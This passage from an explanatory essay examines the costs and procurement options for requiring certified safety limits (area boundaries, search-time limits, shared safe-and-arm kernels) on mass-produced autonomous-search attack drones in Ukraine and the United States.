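Waiting for approval also costs money. BlueBird's co-founder told Koval that Ukrainian makers pay 2 to 7 percent interest a month on loans for parts and production. If a maker borrowed the full $500 for each drone and the finished drones waited 45 days for approval, interest would add $15 to $52 a drone. The maker can avoid most of this interest by getting the design approved before ordering parts for the whole series.

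Needless interventions cost more than the processor in both series. Better position sensing that reduced them from 5 to 1 percent of flights would save $20 a flight, so an army could spend up to $20 more per drone on it and still break even. The loss is smaller if the monitor only withholds arming and the crew recovers the drone. The $25 also leaves out the military consequences of a missed target. Ukraine's drone forces estimate that damaging one target costs $850 on average, according to the Kyiv School of Economics. If needless interventions stopped 5 percent of the flights, the average would rise to about $895.

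### One certification for many makers

Suppose 50 makers each build 2,000 drones of a single design, and certifying a safety kernel costs $2 million. If each maker certifies its own kernel, they spend $100 million in total, or $1,000 a drone. If they all buy the same certified module, they spend $2 million, or $20 a drone. Each maker still has to show that the module works on its airframe, because braking distance, turn radius and radio interference differ between designs. If that costs $50,000 per design, it adds $25 a drone, for a total of $45.

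Ukraine could hardly certify every design separately. Its defense ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026). Certifying a tenth of them at $2 million each would cost about $300 million.

Makers already share guidance modules. The TFL-1 flies on Vyriy's drone and, according to DroneXL (2026), on the Kolibri made by TAF Industries. The defense ministry has certified the module. This shows that small makers will build their drones around another company's electronics if the module is cheap and useful. The TFL-1 would be a poor place for the safety kernel, though, because its developers keep updating its software.

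Common tests are less developed. The Strategist reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies are developing drones with AI and that over 70 AI and computer vision systems are in use at the front. The head of The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1, told the magazine that the industry needs standard benchmarks to compare how these systems perform. Without common tests, each buyer has to check a maker's claims separately.

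The state could require a shared kernel through its purchasing rules. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *MoD Defence Procurement Agency saved nearly UAH 511 million* describes a procedure in which the ministry sets technical requirements for FPV drones and manufacturers, eight in this case, compete to meet them. These requirements are not publicly known to include hard limits on area or search time, but the ministry could add them through the same procedure.

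An optional limit would probably fail in Ukraine's online weapons marketplace, where combat units choose their own drones with state funds. A drone with the limit would cost more and sometimes abandon a mission unnecessarily, so a unit under attack would have little reason to choose it. The ministry would therefore have to require the limit on every drone with autonomous search, including those it buys through the marketplace.

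### What armies already pay for on grenades and shells

A *fuze* makes a munition explode at the right moment, and a *safe-and-arm device* prevents it from exploding earlier. Armies pay for this protection even on cheap munitions. An independent US Army board, founded in 1970, reviews the safety of fuzes for grenades, mines, shells and uncrewed munitions, according to *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026). It also reviews every design change that affects fuze safety. A safety office could review changes to a drone's safety kernel the same way.

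Public budgets give only a rough idea of the cost. The Department of the Air Force's *FY 2026 President's Budget* lists $82.2 million for fuzes in fiscal 2024. The Army's latest request includes $431 million for artillery propellants, fuzes and primers together, compared with $120 million for 155 mm projectiles, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army requests $5.5 billion for Ammunition*. Neither figure shows how much of a shell's price goes to safety, but they do show that armies spend large sums on parts other than the explosive and its casing.

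The comparison is imperfect because a faulty fuze can kill the soldier handling the munition, so an army that pays for a better one protects its own people. A limit on area mainly protects civilians near the target, who have no say in the purchase.

Improvised drone warheads often protect even soldiers poorly. Crews attach hand grenades or anti-tank warheads designed for other uses. Inside Unmanned Systems reports high rates of duds and safety failures in these improvised weapons but gives no numbers. There seems to be no public count of how many Russian or Ukrainian drone warheads have a proper safe-and-arm device. In November 2026, the US Army presented a kit for dropping ordinary mortar rounds from drones. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army MALET kit turns mortar rounds into drone munitions* (2026), one aim was to spare soldiers from removing the rounds' safety mechanisms by hand.

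A small explosive device on a drone went off inside a building at a US Army training center and injured a soldier. In a memo obtained by CBS News (*Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards*), an Army safety specialist wrote that the Pentagon was ignoring basic explosive safety in its rush to field drones. The Army's special operations command called this his opinion, not fact. The device was a training cartridge, so the accident is weak evidence of how reliable combat warheads are.

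American engineers are developing a safe-and-arm device that many small drones can share. It recognizes which warhead a soldier has attached and adjusts its safety settings, according to *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* (Barth, 2026). The device follows CLIK, a common design standard open to industry. The Army plans to move CLIK out of development in 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *Picatinny Arsenal hosts Picatinny CLIK Industry Day to advance UAS payload integration*.

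This device is probably the best existing candidate to carry a shared safety kernel, because it already controls whether the charge can explode. The Drone Dominance Program also requires warheads to have a timer that keeps the charge safe near the launch point, and a function that ends the mission or makes the charge inert. Its minimum requirements don't include a boundary or a maximum search time. A time limit should be fairly easy to add, but a boundary would also need a trustworthy position source.

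Some separate reviews remain even when drones share the device. The program evaluates each warhead together with the drone that carries it, and its announcement calls the review of every new pairing a bottleneck. Manufacturers want the reviews to follow standard criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army DEVCOM Armaments Advances Plug-and-Play Drone Lethality*. A Pentagon office established in July 2026 now enforces common technical standards for uncrewed systems, so the United States, at least, has an organization that could require a shared kernel.

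### Whether an expendable weapon should carry the cost

Opponents of costly limits can point out that the main advantage of these drones is their low price. Ukraine turned to them when it was short of artillery shells, and in 2025 the Pentagon began to treat small drones as consumables. With $50 million, an army could buy 100,000 of the example drones without limits. With limits, at the costs in the table, it would first pay $2.34 million for certification and update checks, then buy about 93,500 drones at $510 each. After subtracting the flights lost to needless interventions, it would have about 88,800 flights, 11 percent fewer than without the limits.

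If a defending army flies fewer drones, an assault may reach its trenches. The army might also replace the missing flights with artillery, which can be less accurate and put more civilians at risk. These risks are a serious objection to expensive limits on drones that a pilot steers to a chosen target. The objection is weaker for drones that search on their own, since an army can fly piloted drones in some of the same places.

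Supporters of limits reply that a cheap drone's explosion is no less dangerous, and that a low price lets an army launch far more drones. Suppose the limits prevent one wrong attack in every 2,000 flights. Over 100,000 flights, they would prevent 50 wrong attacks at a total cost of $5.84 million, or about $117,000 each. A maker of only 2,000 drones would spend $2.41 million to prevent one wrong attack.

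Producing drones in large numbers therefore increases the expected harm and makes it cheaper to prevent. Both effects are reasons to require limits on mass-produced drones with autonomous search, even if each drone is expendable, but they do not justify making every small workshop pay for its own certification. A workshop that cannot afford a shared module could still sell piloted drones, but an army should not buy drones with autonomous search from it merely because they are cheaper without the limits.
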